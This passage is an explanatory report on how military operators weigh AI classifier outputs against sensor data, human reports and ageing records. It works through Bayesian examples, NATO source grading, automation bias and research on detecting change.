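# How people weigh AI advice against other information in military and other fast-changing decisions

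## The decision-maker, the sources and the AI system

Military commanders, analysts and operators increasingly use AI decision-support systems to make decisions. These systems give a person an assessment or a recommendation, which the person may accept, change or reject. The person must decide how much weight to give the system's output, radar and camera data, reports from other people, stored records and their own existing beliefs. The time available for this may range from seconds for an air defence operator to days for an intelligence analyst.

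In an invented but ordinary case, an operator has an unidentified aircraft on the screen, and a classifier (software that sorts objects into types) has labelled it "military". The radar track shows it descending towards the operator's position at a speed that would suit an airliner or a military jet. Four minutes ago, a patrol boat's crew radioed that they had heard a large aircraft climbing overhead. The flight schedule lists an airliner on roughly this route, due twenty minutes earlier. The operator has about fifteen seconds to choose between hostile, civil and unknown. Choosing "unknown" also has consequences, because the aircraft is still approaching.

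None of these inputs is obviously wrong. The airliner may be late. The boat's crew may have heard some other aircraft, or this one before it began its descent. The label may come from the same radar track the operator is looking at, in which case it is much less independent than it appears.

### From sensor to order

To detect aircraft, the software compares the incoming signal with background noise and marks a contact when the signal crosses a threshold. Engineers choose that threshold. A lower one misses fewer aircraft but marks more false contacts, such as birds. A classifier then labels each contact.

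The next step is fusion, in which the software works out which radar returns, transponder signals and reports belong to the same object and merges them into a single track with one position and one identity. A mistake at this step is hard to spot afterwards. If the software attaches one aircraft's transponder code to another aircraft's track, the operator sees a consistent track that several sources appear to support.

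The software then ranks the tracks by a threat score that combines speed, heading, distance and identity. The ranking influences the decision before the operator has weighed anything, because tracks at the bottom of the list get little attention. Finally, the system may propose an action, such as warning the aircraft by radio, sending a fighter to look, firing or waiting. The proposal becomes an order when a person with the authority accepts or alters it.

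Each step uses the output of the one before and tends to pass on less information than it received. For example, a classifier that gave "military" a 60 per cent chance may pass on only the label, so the eventual proposal will not include the 60 per cent unless the designers took care to keep it.

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that as machines do more to sort information, spot anomalies and generate possible explanations, people move from assembling the picture to interpreting it. In his example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley as oddly spaced, too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers guess that the formation may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable such as air defences. They adjust the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either guess, and it updates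 its assessment as data come in. This is a good use of the software, but the later assessment depends partly on what the soldiers told the model to look for, so they should be careful about treating it as independent support for their guesses.

Accepting a fused picture differs from accepting a recommendation because the picture describes what is there now, and somebody could check it with enough time. Pfaff notes that when a classifier labels an object as a tank, an operator can go back to the sensor data to check. Nobody can check an AI-drafted course of action this way, because nobody knows beforehand whether it will work. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was a good choice, since the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a spurious correlation can succeed.

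A recommendation also depends on a judgement about which mistake is worse. Advice to fire on an aircraft, for example, depends on a guess about what the aircraft is and on how bad it would be to shoot down an airliner compared with letting an attacker through. An operator who accepts the advice also accepts that trade-off, usually without seeing it. One possible remedy is to show more than one answer. *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022), from the US Army Research Laboratory, suggests that when knowledge is imperfect, a range of near-optimal solutions may help a commander more than a single "optimal" one.

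The distinction between giving information and recommending an action is less clear in practice. An operator with fifteen seconds to decide won't reopen the raw radar data, so they take the system's label on trust even if they could check it in principle. And if the rules for opening fire depend on whether a target is labelled "hostile", a system that applies that label comes close to recommending fire.

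### The other sources

NATO's intelligence doctrine, *AJP-2*, uses "source" to mean any person or thing that can supply information, which covers everything the operator might consult.

Sensors register energy or particles that objects emit, reflect or modify. Boredom doesn't affect them, but they have blind spots, and an enemy can jam or fool them. The doctrine therefore requires intelligence staff to tell commanders about the limits of each sensor, including its vulnerability to deception. It also recommends using data from one sensor to point another. This is sensible, but the second sensor is then pointed only where the first one detected something, so both can miss the same aircraft.

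A human report can include things radar can't measure, such as what a pilot said or how a crowd behaved, and the person who made it can sometimes answer questions. But human reports arrive late and pass through several people. The doctrine advises caution with casual sources, people who offer information unasked, because the collector has no past reports to judge them by.

Stored databases hold what NATO calls basic intelligence, which is reference material such as lists of enemy units, equipment performance or, in the example, a flight schedule. Current intelligence describes the situation now, and the doctrine calls it perishable. The schedule shows the operator where an airliner should be. That is weak evidence of what a particular dot on the screen is, though much better than no evidence.

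The operator's own judgment is both an input and the means of weighing the other inputs. It draws on training and experience that no database holds, but it is also subject to known biases. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people handle false or misleading information. It reports that people tend to believe what they are told whether or not they are busy, that a repeated statement seems truer than a new one, and that sources with more apparent authority carry more weight. Most of this research concerns civilians, often judging headlines, so it is uncertain how strongly the findings apply in an air defence post. Still, repetition could mislead an operator when one radar reading appears on a map, in an alert and in a written summary. These are dependent sources (sources that share data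 or methods), so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

### How NATO forces grade a report

Armed forces dealt with unreliable sources long before they had software. NATO forces use a letter to rate the source and a number to rate the particular piece of information. The wording below follows STANAG 2511, a NATO agreement of January 2003, which Dragos reproduced in a post to a research forum. NATO has since replaced the agreement.

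| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable: successful before, some doubt in a given case | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable: occasional past use, some confidence | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful |
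| E | Unreliable: unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged: no past use | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The analyst has to assign the two marks separately. A probably true item from a usually reliable source gets B2, but if there is no basis for judging an item from the same source, it gets B6. F means that the analyst doesn't know how reliable the source is, and 6 means that the analyst doesn't know whether the item is true, so neither is the lowest rating even though each is listed last on its scale.

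An analyst can give a new item a 1 only if certain that it comes from a different source than the information already on file. If the analyst isn't sure the sources are independent but earlier reports make the item likely enough, it gets a 2. The scheme therefore has a rule against counting one source twice, which many computer displays lack.

It also has weaknesses. Information that conflicts with the target's established pattern of behaviour gets a poor mark, a 4 for some conflict and a 5 for marked conflict. This usually makes sense, but it means that an accurate report of something unprecedented gets a poor mark, while deceptive information that fits the expected pattern gets a decent one. The marks also don't fall as a report gets older. Researchers have tested whether officers treat the letter and the number as separate judgements.

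A classifier's label, such as "military", is hard to place in this table. The letter depends on a source's record, but a classifier's record applies only to a particular version of the software, set of sensors and kind of setting. After an update, or a move from desert to coast, an analyst could argue for an F. It is also unclear whether the source is the classifier or the radar that feeds it. The number is just as hard to assign, because an output that the software has fused from five reports cannot confirm any of the five, and an analyst who cannot see the inputs cannot rule out that the output draws on the report it seems to confirm.

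In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, said one of his main worries was that allied commanders will face conflicting intelligence reports from different nations. He said NATO has had common standards for air defence and data formats for decades. He thought it was still an open question whether the alliance will apply the same rigour to AI before the technology develops faster than the rules, and he expected the next three years to settle it.

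American intelligence staffs have a similar gap. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* sets out a research question from the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing about how to verify that summaries by large language models meet American standards for intelligence analysis, which include objectivity and traceability to sources. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay that has not been peer reviewed, claims that most analysts who must interpret AI outputs get little training in what those outputs represent. So for now, the weight an AI output receives depends a lot on who reads it.

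### Ways for information to be uncertain

A two-character grade combines several different problems. The US Army Research Laboratory has tried to separate them under the name "uncertainty of information". Raglin, Emlet and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sources and the Uncertainty of Information (UoI) Experimental Research*, list seven descriptions: inconsistent, corrupt, disjoint, incomplete, imprecise, complicated and questionable. They also asked 26 soldiers to rank four places where problems can start. A device can malfunction, the information itself can have gaps or errors, a network can drop out, and a display can fail to convey the right message.

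For a fast-moving decision the list has two holes, since it contains no entry for information that has gone out of date and none for information that an enemy has planted. Hung and colleagues, at the same laboratory, come closer when they describe the material from which battlefield AI must learn as "dinky, dirty, dynamic, and deceptive data". Putting the two together gives five categories that cover most of the operator's troubles:

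- **Missing.** The aircraft is not sending a transponder code, or the data link has lost it.
- **Imprecise.** The boat's crew reported "a large aircraft", which fits an airliner and a bomber.
- **Contradictory.** The radar track shows a descent and the crew reported a climb.
- **Stale.** Stale information was correct when someone recorded it but may no longer be. The report of a climb is four minutes old, and an aircraft can do a lot in four minutes.
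- **Deceptive.** A hostile aircraft transmits a civilian code.

Different categories of uncertainty call for different responses. Collecting more data helps when information is missing, but it may make deception worse if the new data come through a channel the enemy controls. A stale track is harder to notice than a contradiction because it can look normal on the screen. Kemmerer (2008), in *Tactical decision making under categorical uncertainty with applications to modeling and simulation*, separated ambiguous or missing information from conflicting information to see whether they affect decision speed differently. Raglin and colleagues began with a weighted sum that gives a single uncertainty value for each decision. A single number is convenient for a computer, but an operator who sees only the total cannot tell whether to wait for more data or to distrust the data already there.

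Allred and colleagues distinguish misinformation, which is false whatever the sender's intention, from disinformation, which is deliberately false, and malinformation, which is true but used to do harm. An enemy who lets a real convoy be seen to draw attention away from another is using malinformation, and checking whether the sighting is accurate will not reveal the deception.

Waiting for the uncertainty to clear also has drawbacks. Under NATO's doctrine, 80 per cent of the intelligence on time is better than all of it too late, and commanders should accept that shorter assessments are less certain. In return, staff must make clear what they don't know, so that the commander can place "appropriate weight" on what they do know.

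### Weight, and the ways to get it wrong

The weight of an input is how far it moves a person's judgment. If the operator puts the chance that the aircraft is military at 30 per cent before the label appears and at 70 per cent afterwards, the label has moved the judgment by 40 points. Whether that is too much depends on the label's reliability, meaning how often the classifier is right under the conditions of use, and on its independence, meaning how much it adds to what the operator already knew from the track. A person makes a weighting error when they give an input more or less weight than its reliability and independence warrant.

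Calibration is how closely a person's confidence in a source matches how often the source is right. An operator who treats the label as right nine times in ten, when it is right seven times in ten, is badly calibrated. A person can be well calibrated even with a mediocre source, if they know it is right six times in ten and treat it that way.

Automation bias means following automated advice that is wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no alert. Researchers call the first an error of commission. For example, the software labels an airliner hostile and the operator accepts the label. The second is an error of omission, as when a low, fast aircraft crosses the screen without triggering an alert and the operator does nothing. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting automated advice that should be followed.

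The same person can rely on an AI system too little in one way and too much in another. An operator who has had three false alarms in a morning may ignore a fourth that is real, yet still assume the sky is empty whenever the screen shows no alarm. Calling this operator "trusting" or "distrustful" of AI would explain very little.

Agreeing with an AI system that turns out to be wrong is not necessarily an error. Suppose a system classifies 90 aircraft in 100 correctly and the operator alone would manage 75. An operator who always follows the system makes 10 mistakes instead of 25. All 10 count as automation bias under the usual definition, and an investigator who examined only those cases would find a person who followed bad advice every time. Whether the operator weighted anything wrongly depends on what other information was available. If the operator could have used the schedule and the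 boat's report to identify some of those 10 errors, the operator gave the label too much weight. If no available information could have helped, following the label was the right policy despite the mistakes.

So it matters what a study measures. In laboratory experiments, researchers know the right answer and can measure how far advice moves each person's estimate, but the task usually has little at stake. In simulated military tasks, they can make the aid fail at chosen moments and count how many people notice. Survey experiments record what officers and soldiers say they would do. Exercises show how fast a staff works with real software, but often there is no agreed right answer to score the staff's work against. Inquiries reconstruct decisions in which people died, and they start from cases that went wrong.

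## How conflicting and ageing information should be weighed in theory

To show that an operator gave a report too much weight, we need some idea of the right weight. We can calculate it using probability theory if we can quantify how reliable the sources are. The calculations are simple, but few people would guess the results.

### Two reports that disagree

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule then takes one multiplication:

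odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

In an invented example, 20 per cent of the unidentified aircraft that appear in a particular place and manner are hostile. An AI system labels one of them "hostile". The system is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not an aircraft is hostile, so it gives that label to 90 per cent of hostile aircraft and 10 per cent of the others. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9. Multiplying the initial odds of 0.25 (20 to 80) by 9 gives odds of 2.25 that the aircraft is hostile. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is 2.25 / 3.25, or 69 per cent.

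The probability that an aircraft labelled "hostile" is hostile is again 69 per cent, even though the system is right 90 per cent of the time. Among 100 such aircraft, 20 are hostile, and the system labels 18 of those "hostile". It also wrongly labels 8 of the other 80 "hostile". So 18 of the 26 "hostile" labels, or 69 per cent, are correct.

An observer who is right 70 per cent of the time, and who hasn't seen the label, now reports that the aircraft is not hostile. Such an observer would report "not hostile" for 30 per cent of hostile aircraft and 70 per cent of the others, a ratio of 3/7, or about 0.43. The odds that the aircraft is hostile therefore fall from 2.25 to 0.96, and the chance falls from 69 to 49 per cent. An operator would make a weighting error by siding with the better source and staying at 69 per cent, or by deciding that the two reports cancelled out and going back to 20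 per cent.

The same label should move people by different amounts if they start with different estimates. A likelihood ratio of 9 raises an estimate of 20 per cent to 69 per cent, but raises an estimate of 90 per cent only to 99 per cent. A researcher who measures weight in percentage points therefore has to know where each person started.

Now suppose the enemy has camouflaged its aircraft and the AI is right only 70 per cent of the time. The AI's ratio drops from 9 to 7/3 while the observer's stays at 3/7, so the two reports now cancel and the chance returns to 20 per cent. In theory, the operator only has to replace 9 with 7/3, but people find this kind of correction harder. Allred and colleagues describe research on the "continued influence effect", in which false information continues to shape people's judgements after they have received a correction.

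Real camouflage would probably make the system worse in only one direction, because it makes hostile aircraft look harmless and does nothing to airliners. If the system now catches only 70 per cent of hostile aircraft but still mislabels just 10 per cent of the others, a "hostile" label has a ratio of 7, nearly as good as before. The "not hostile" label loses far more of its value, since it used to cut the odds that an aircraft is hostile to a ninth and now cuts them only to a third. If the system says "not hostile" and the observer reports the opposite, the chance that the aircraft is hostile is now 43 per cent instead of 20. A single accuracy figure does not show this difference, so an operator needs to know both how often each source catches hostile aircraft and how often it raises a false alarm.

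### Sources that share their evidence

The calculation multiplied one ratio for each report, which is correct only if the sources err independently, so that a mistake by the AI does not make a mistake by the observer more likely. Suppose the observer had agreed with the AI. If he reached that view independently, the odds rise from 2.25 to 5.25 and the chance that the aircraft is hostile rises to 84 per cent. If he was just reading the label off a shared screen, he would have said "hostile" whatever the aircraft was, so his report has a ratio of 1 and the chance stays at 69 per cent.

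Most real cases fall between always copying and always looking independently. Suppose the observer copies the screen half the time and looks for himself the other half, and the operator can't tell which he did today.

| How the observer forms a view | Chance of hostile if he agrees with the AI | Chance of hostile if he disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Always looks for himself | 84% | 49% |
| Copies the AI half the time | 75% | 49% |
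| Always copies the AI | 69% | Cannot happen |

If an observer sometimes copies what the screen shows, his agreement with it is weaker evidence, but his disagreement keeps its full weight because he must have looked for himself. It might even deserve more weight than usual if he contradicts the screen only when he is very sure.

According to *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025), the standard view is that dependence between sources makes evidence redundant and people overconfident. *Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) had argued that this view is too simple and that dependence can sometimes be an informational advantage. For an operator, the standard view is still the safer starting point when everyone agrees.

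People don't reliably give less weight to views that aren't independent. *Social influence and informational independence*, a preregistered study with 200 participants, found that people gave other people's views the same weight whether or not those views were independent. The paper also reports that earlier results conflict, with people discounting dependent views in one experiment but not in another. Radiologists with AI advice have also failed to discount information that wasn't independent.

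Engineers meet this problem when they fuse sensor data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, lists ways two streams of measurements can become correlated. For example, both may reuse the same map, or one may already include measurements from the other. Software that fuses them as if they were independent reports a margin of error that is too small. One remedy is for each unit to pass on only what was new in its measurements, instead of its full conclusion. Another, covariance intersection, combines two estimates without needing to know how they are correlated. The result is a little less accurate, but it never understates the uncertainty in the data.

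People can apply rough versions of both remedies. An operator can ask the observer what he saw ("two engines, no markings") instead of what he concluded. If there is no time to ask, the operator can give little extra weight to a report that agrees. Likewise, when several people check an AI output in turn, a further check catches errors only to the extent that the checker isn't relying on the earlier ones.

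### How a record loses value with age

Suppose an analyst lists a building as military in an intelligence database, with 95 per cent confidence, and buildings of this type have a 5 per cent chance of changing use each year. The chance that the building is still military is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, after one year, and 0.95 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 57 per cent, after ten. The entry still reads "military, 95 per cent", though nobody made a mistake. Stale records of this kind are at issue in the strike on Minab, in Iran.

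The calculation assumes that a building which stops being military never becomes military again. If civilian buildings also became military at 5 per cent a year, the figure after ten years would be 66 per cent. In both cases, as the record ages, an estimate based on it moves towards what an analyst would have believed without it.

An old record should also be easier to overturn with new evidence. Suppose a source that is right 70 per cent of the time now reports that the building is no longer military. If the existing entry is new and 95 per cent likely to be right, this report lowers the chance that the building is military only to 89 per cent. If the entry is ten years old, the report lowers the chance from 57 per cent to 36, so a recent report from a mediocre source can overturn an old entry from a good one.

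How much weight an old report deserves depends on how quickly the thing it describes changes, so age alone is a poor guide. If a climbing aircraft has a 20 per cent chance each minute of levelling off or starting down, a report that it is climbing has a 41 per cent chance of still holding after four minutes. A report of a bridge's location may hold for fifty years. Databases usually record when somebody entered or updated an item, which isn't necessarily when anybody last observed what it describes, so an old observation copied into a new system may carry a recent date.

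### When to act and when to wait

A probability doesn't settle what to do. Let F be the harm of firing on an aircraft that is not hostile (a false alarm) and M the harm of holding fire against one that is (a miss). Firing does less expected harm when the chance of a hostile aircraft, p, satisfies

p > F / (F + M)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If shooting down an airliner is twice as bad as letting an attacker through, the threshold is 67 per cent, and the AI's label alone (69 per cent) is just enough to exceed it. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 per cent, and the operator also needs the observer's independent agreement. Sensors cannot measure the two harms, F and M, so an operator who accepts any advice to fire also accepts a trade-off between them.

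A further report is useful only if it might change the action. In the case where downing an airliner is twice as bad as a successful attack, the harms can be scored as 200 and 100. Firing straight after the AI's label has an expected harm of 62, which is the 31 per cent chance that the aircraft isn't hostile times 200. If the operator waits for the independent observer and fires only if he says "hostile", the expected harm drops to 39.

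That is a large gain, but the aircraft keeps approaching while the operator waits. If a later shot would still succeed, waiting is better as long as a hostile aircraft has less than about a 46 per cent chance of attacking before the report arrives. The operator should therefore wait when the aircraft is slow and far away, but probably not when a missile is ten seconds out.

The same report can be useless if the harms are weighed differently. If shooting down an airliner is nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, the threshold for firing is a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile. The observer's agreement would bring that chance to 84 per cent and his disagreement to 49, so the operator holds fire either way and gains nothing by waiting for him. An observer who only repeats the AI's picture is never worth waiting for. Staffs that ask for "one more source" out of habit may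 be delaying the decision without improving it.

### Noticing that a source has changed

These calculations take each source's reliability as given, but reliability can change, as the AI's did because of the camouflage. An operator can use the same rule to detect such a change. Suppose the AI is either still right 90 per cent of the time or has fallen to 70, and the operator learns afterwards which labels were correct. An error is three times as likely if the AI has degraded (30 per cent against 10), so each error triples the odds that it has. Each correct label multiplies those odds by 7/9, so it takes more than four correct labels to offset one error. Six errors in twenty labels favour degradation by about 22 to 1, which would raise an initial suspicion of 10 per cent to about 71 per cent.

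In war the operator often never learns which labels were correct, but can instead track how often the sources disagree. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time and an independent one that is right 70 per cent of the time should disagree about 34 per cent of the time. If the better source's accuracy falls to 70 per cent, disagreement rises to 42 per cent. Detecting that rise with any confidence takes well over a hundred contacts, and even then the operator knows only that one of the sources has changed, not which one.

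Tracking software can be checked as it runs because it predicts where each measurement should fall and how large the error should be. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends continuously comparing actual errors with the predicted range. Errors that stay outside that range are a sign that the engineers have overlooked a correlation or a timing fault, or that their estimate of the sensor's noise is wrong. A classifier that outputs only a label can't be checked this way because it doesn't provide a predicted error range.

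In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) ran three experiments with University of Chicago students to test how well people do this without software. A computer drew coloured balls one at a time from an urn that held mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn that held mostly blue ones. The participants knew how likely a switch was (between 2 and 20 per cent per draw) and how different the urns were. A blue ball was weak evidence of a switch when the mix was 60:40 and strong evidence when it was 90:10. The participants therefore had everything they needed to work out the right answer, as operators almost never do.

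In one experiment, 40 people estimated after each of ten balls how likely it was that the switch had happened. They changed their estimates too little in 11 of the 12 combinations of switch rate and mix. The shortfall was largest when switches were most frequent and the balls were clearest. There, a blue ball should typically have changed the estimate by 23 points but changed it by 12. Massey and Wu then chose sequences for which the right answer was nearly the same in every setting. On these, people reacted too little in unstable settings with precise signals and too much in stable settings with noisy ones.

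Another 50 people only predicted the next ball's colour, and earned nine cents for each correct prediction. Since both kinds of error cost the same, they should have changed to blue once the chance of a switch passed 50 per cent. On average, they waited until it was 90 per cent in the most unstable and precise setting, but changed at 11 per cent in the most stable and noisy one.

Massey and Wu use the term "system neglect" for people's tendency to respond mainly to the signal in front of them and too little to what they know about how often things change and how good the signal is. The hypothesis predicts how people's reactions differ between settings, but not whether they are too slow overall. That varied by task, with participants mostly too slow when stating probabilities and too quick when predicting colours. If the pattern carries over to military work, an operator with a good sensor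 in a fast-moving battle would be slow to accept that the situation had changed, while one with a poor sensor in a quiet sector would keep seeing changes that hadn't happened.

In a recent replication, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) measured the size of the error by giving much the same task to 30 people in a brain scanner. On average, participants behaved as if a 1 per cent chance of change were 3.7 per cent and a 10 per cent chance were 6.5 per cent. They treated a likelihood ratio of 9 as if it were 3.5, and a ratio of 1.5 as if it were 2. An operator who underweighted the AI's label in the same way would put the chance of a hostile aircraft at 47 per cent instead of 69 per cent.

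The same distortions would skew judgements of how reliable an old record is. If a type of site has a 1 per cent chance of changing use each year, a ten-year-old record has an 86 per cent chance of still being correct, but someone with these habits would put it at 65 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the correct figure is 33 per cent and they would say 49. They would discard records of stable sites too soon and rely on records of changeable sites for too long. These figures are only approximate because they extrapolate from judgements about coloured balls to judgements about buildings.

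Practice has a limited effect. Massey and Wu's participants improved early in the session, then stopped improving while still showing considerable neglect. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) compared 12 settings and found clear improvement in some and almost none in others. The difference depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was, and military feedback is rarely consistent.

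### Keeping "unknown" apart from "50 per cent"

An operator who says the chance that a claim is true is 50 per cent may have strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang began to develop in the 1990s, distinguishes these cases. It represents an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. Strong evidence on both sides is represented as 0.5 belief, 0.5 disbelief and no uncertainty, and complete ignorance as an uncertainty of 1. An opinion also includes a base rate, which is the probability to use when there is no evidence.

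*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) explains that more evidence means less uncertainty. A common convention adds 2 to the number of cases and counts those 2 as uncertainty. A classifier that was right in 9 trials out of 10 then gets a belief of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.17, while one with the same 90 per cent accuracy over 100 trials gets 0.88 and 0.02.

*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) also sets out the system's rule for passing on a source's opinion. The listener multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by the listener's own belief in the source, and the rest becomes uncertainty. Suppose an operator's opinion of the AI is 0.7 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty, and the AI's opinion that an aircraft is hostile is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. The operator's opinion that the aircraft is hostile is then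 0.56 belief, 0.07 disbelief and 0.37 uncertainty. To turn this into a single probability that the aircraft is hostile, the operator multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate of 20 per cent and adds the result to the belief, which gives 63 per cent.

Under this rule, distrust of a source never counts as evidence against what the source reports. If a known liar says the aircraft is hostile, the operator goes back to the base rate. Under Bayes' rule, a source that is wrong 70 per cent of the time is still useful, because the operator can treat its reports as evidence for the opposite. Which treatment is better depends on whether the source is consistently wrong or just unpredictable. For most bad sources, and for anything a NATO analyst would grade F or 6, recording "unknown" seems more honest.

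Subjective logic still requires the user to know whether sources are dependent, because it has separate rules for combining sources that saw different evidence and sources that saw the same evidence. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) points out that some of the rules are well defined only for two sources at a time, so with three or more the result can depend on the order in which the reports are combined. The paper provides versions of two of the rules that combine all the sources at once.

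The extra number helps very little if the operator has to act immediately, since 50 per cent from ignorance and 50 per cent from conflicting evidence fall on the same side of any threshold. It does help the operator decide whether to wait for more information, because one decent report can change a 50 per cent estimate based on ignorance a lot but will hardly change one based on forty reports.

In *Army researchers suggest uncertainty may be key in battlefield decision making*, Swartout (2018) reports that Jin-Hee Cho of the US Army Research Laboratory and Sibel Adali of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute extended subjective logic to model people who share information of mixed quality. They concluded that high uncertainty can help because it lets a small amount of good information have an effect, and that less information is better when nobody can verify its quality. Their result holds only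 if people are not biased towards the false information. An enemy who plants false reports is trying to create that bias, so the finding is less reassuring for commanders than the Army's headline suggests.

### What the theory needs and rarely gets

The example was easy to work through because it gave numbers for how reliable each source was. In war, nobody gives the operator these numbers. The AI's test record may not carry over to the place where it is used, and hardly anybody records how often the observer is right.

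The 20 per cent is just as hard to estimate. It might mean the share of all aircraft on this route that are hostile, which is tiny, or the hostile share of only those aircraft that descend towards a warship without answering the radio, which is much larger. The narrower group seems the better choice, but if the AI also used the descent to reach its label, the operator counts the descent twice.

One way to handle uncertain probabilities is to calculate with ranges. Suppose the starting chance that a target is hostile is between 10 and 30 per cent. The AI, which is 70 to 90 per cent reliable, says "hostile", and an observer who is 70 per cent reliable says "not hostile". The chance that the target is hostile is then between 10 and 62 per cent. If the threshold for firing is 67 per cent, the whole range falls below it and the operator should hold fire. If the range straddles the threshold, the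 operator at least knows that the decision depends on an unknown number.

Information is harder to weigh when an enemy may be falsifying it than when it is merely incomplete. Suppose 95 per cent of airliners send a civilian transponder code and only 5 per cent of hostile aircraft do. Receiving the code then cuts the odds that an aircraft is hostile to a nineteenth of their previous value. If the enemy starts sending the code from half its aircraft, the odds fall only by about half. A source's past record does not protect against this, because an enemy can leave the source alone for months and corrupt it on the day that matters. The enemy gains more from doing so when the operator relies more on the source. A rate of change estimated from past data has the same weakness, because the enemy chooses when the change happens. The operator can still calculate the odds correctly by including the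 chance of deception in each likelihood ratio, but must guess that chance because it depends on the enemy's plans.

### Experts who recognise instead of calculating

A more basic objection is that skilled people in a hurry don't do anything like this, yet often decide well. The psychologist Gary Klein made the case from studies of officers who command firefighting crews. In 1986 he and two colleagues asked how these officers chose between options when they had no time to compare them. They found that the officers usually thought of only one option, though they had expected them to narrow the choice to two.

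Klein calls this the recognition-primed decision. The officer recognises the fire as a familiar type, and a plausible action comes to mind. The officer imagines carrying it out and goes ahead if it seems to work. If it has a flaw, the officer adjusts it, or moves to the next most plausible action if adjustment fails. The officer does not estimate odds at any point. Other researchers have since found the same pattern in military command and control and in the management of offshore oil installations.

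Daniel Kahneman started from the opposite view. As a young psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results indicated that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained confident in them. He and Klein later set out to describe where they disagreed and found that they agreed on most points. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that help predict what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

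Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test did. Long-range political forecasters don't meet the first, and in a fifteen-year study experts predicted no better than untrained newspaper readers. Confidence doesn't show which group an expert belongs to because, as Kahneman and Klein note, it depends more on how consistent the evidence is than on how good it is. Evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy" therefore leaves people too sure of themselves.

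Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker, as an uncertain setting in which skill still helps. They also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. Experts in that review did better with static material than with changing material. People can also be expert in some parts of their work and not in others. A firefighter with twenty years of house fires has not learned the patterns of a fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding, although Klein regards the ability to notice that a situation is strange as a mark of the real expert.

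By these conditions, an air defence operator's sense of how airliners behave probably deserves trust, because the operator has watched thousands of them. The operator's sense of how attackers behave is more doubtful, since most operators have met attackers only in simulators, where designers chose the cues. A sense of when the AI is wrong is useful only if the operator has used that version of the software for a long time and learned which of its labels were mistaken. An update can suddenly make that skill obsolete without the operator feeling any less skilled.

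The evidence for recognition is also limited, because Klein and his colleagues mostly identify experts by their reputation among their peers. Reputation shows that they are better than other practitioners, but not how close they come to the best possible use of the information. When researchers have compared experts with simple formulas, the formulas have usually been more accurate. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians weighed the results of a personality test, then compared the models' diagnoses of new patients with the clinicians' own. The models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same weights every time.

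That result suggests leaving the arithmetic to the people who set the firing thresholds, decide how a display marks old or copied information, and choose when to retest the AI, because they have months to do it beforehand. Operators won't multiply odds in fifteen seconds, and training them to try would be a mistake.

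## Laboratory experiments on taking advice from AI

Psychologists mostly use a design called the judge-advisor system to measure how much advice influences people. A person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate of the same thing, and then gives a final answer. The researcher compares the person's two answers to see how much the advice changed the estimate.

### Measuring the weight of advice

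The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an analyst counts 40 vehicles in an aerial photograph, an AI system reports 60, and the analyst settles on 46. The analyst has moved 6 of the 20 vehicles between the two counts, so the weight of advice is 30 per cent. The measure ranges from 0 per cent for someone who ignores the advice to 100 per cent for someone who adopts it.

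A weight of 30 per cent is too low only if the AI is about as accurate as the analyst, or more accurate. If they are equally accurate, the best policy is to average their estimates, which gives the AI a weight of 50 per cent. If the analyst is typically off by 20 vehicles and the AI by 10, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the AI is 80 per cent (20² / (20² + 10²)). If those error sizes are reversed, the best weight is 20 per cent, and an analyst who gives the AI 30 per cent is trusting it too much.

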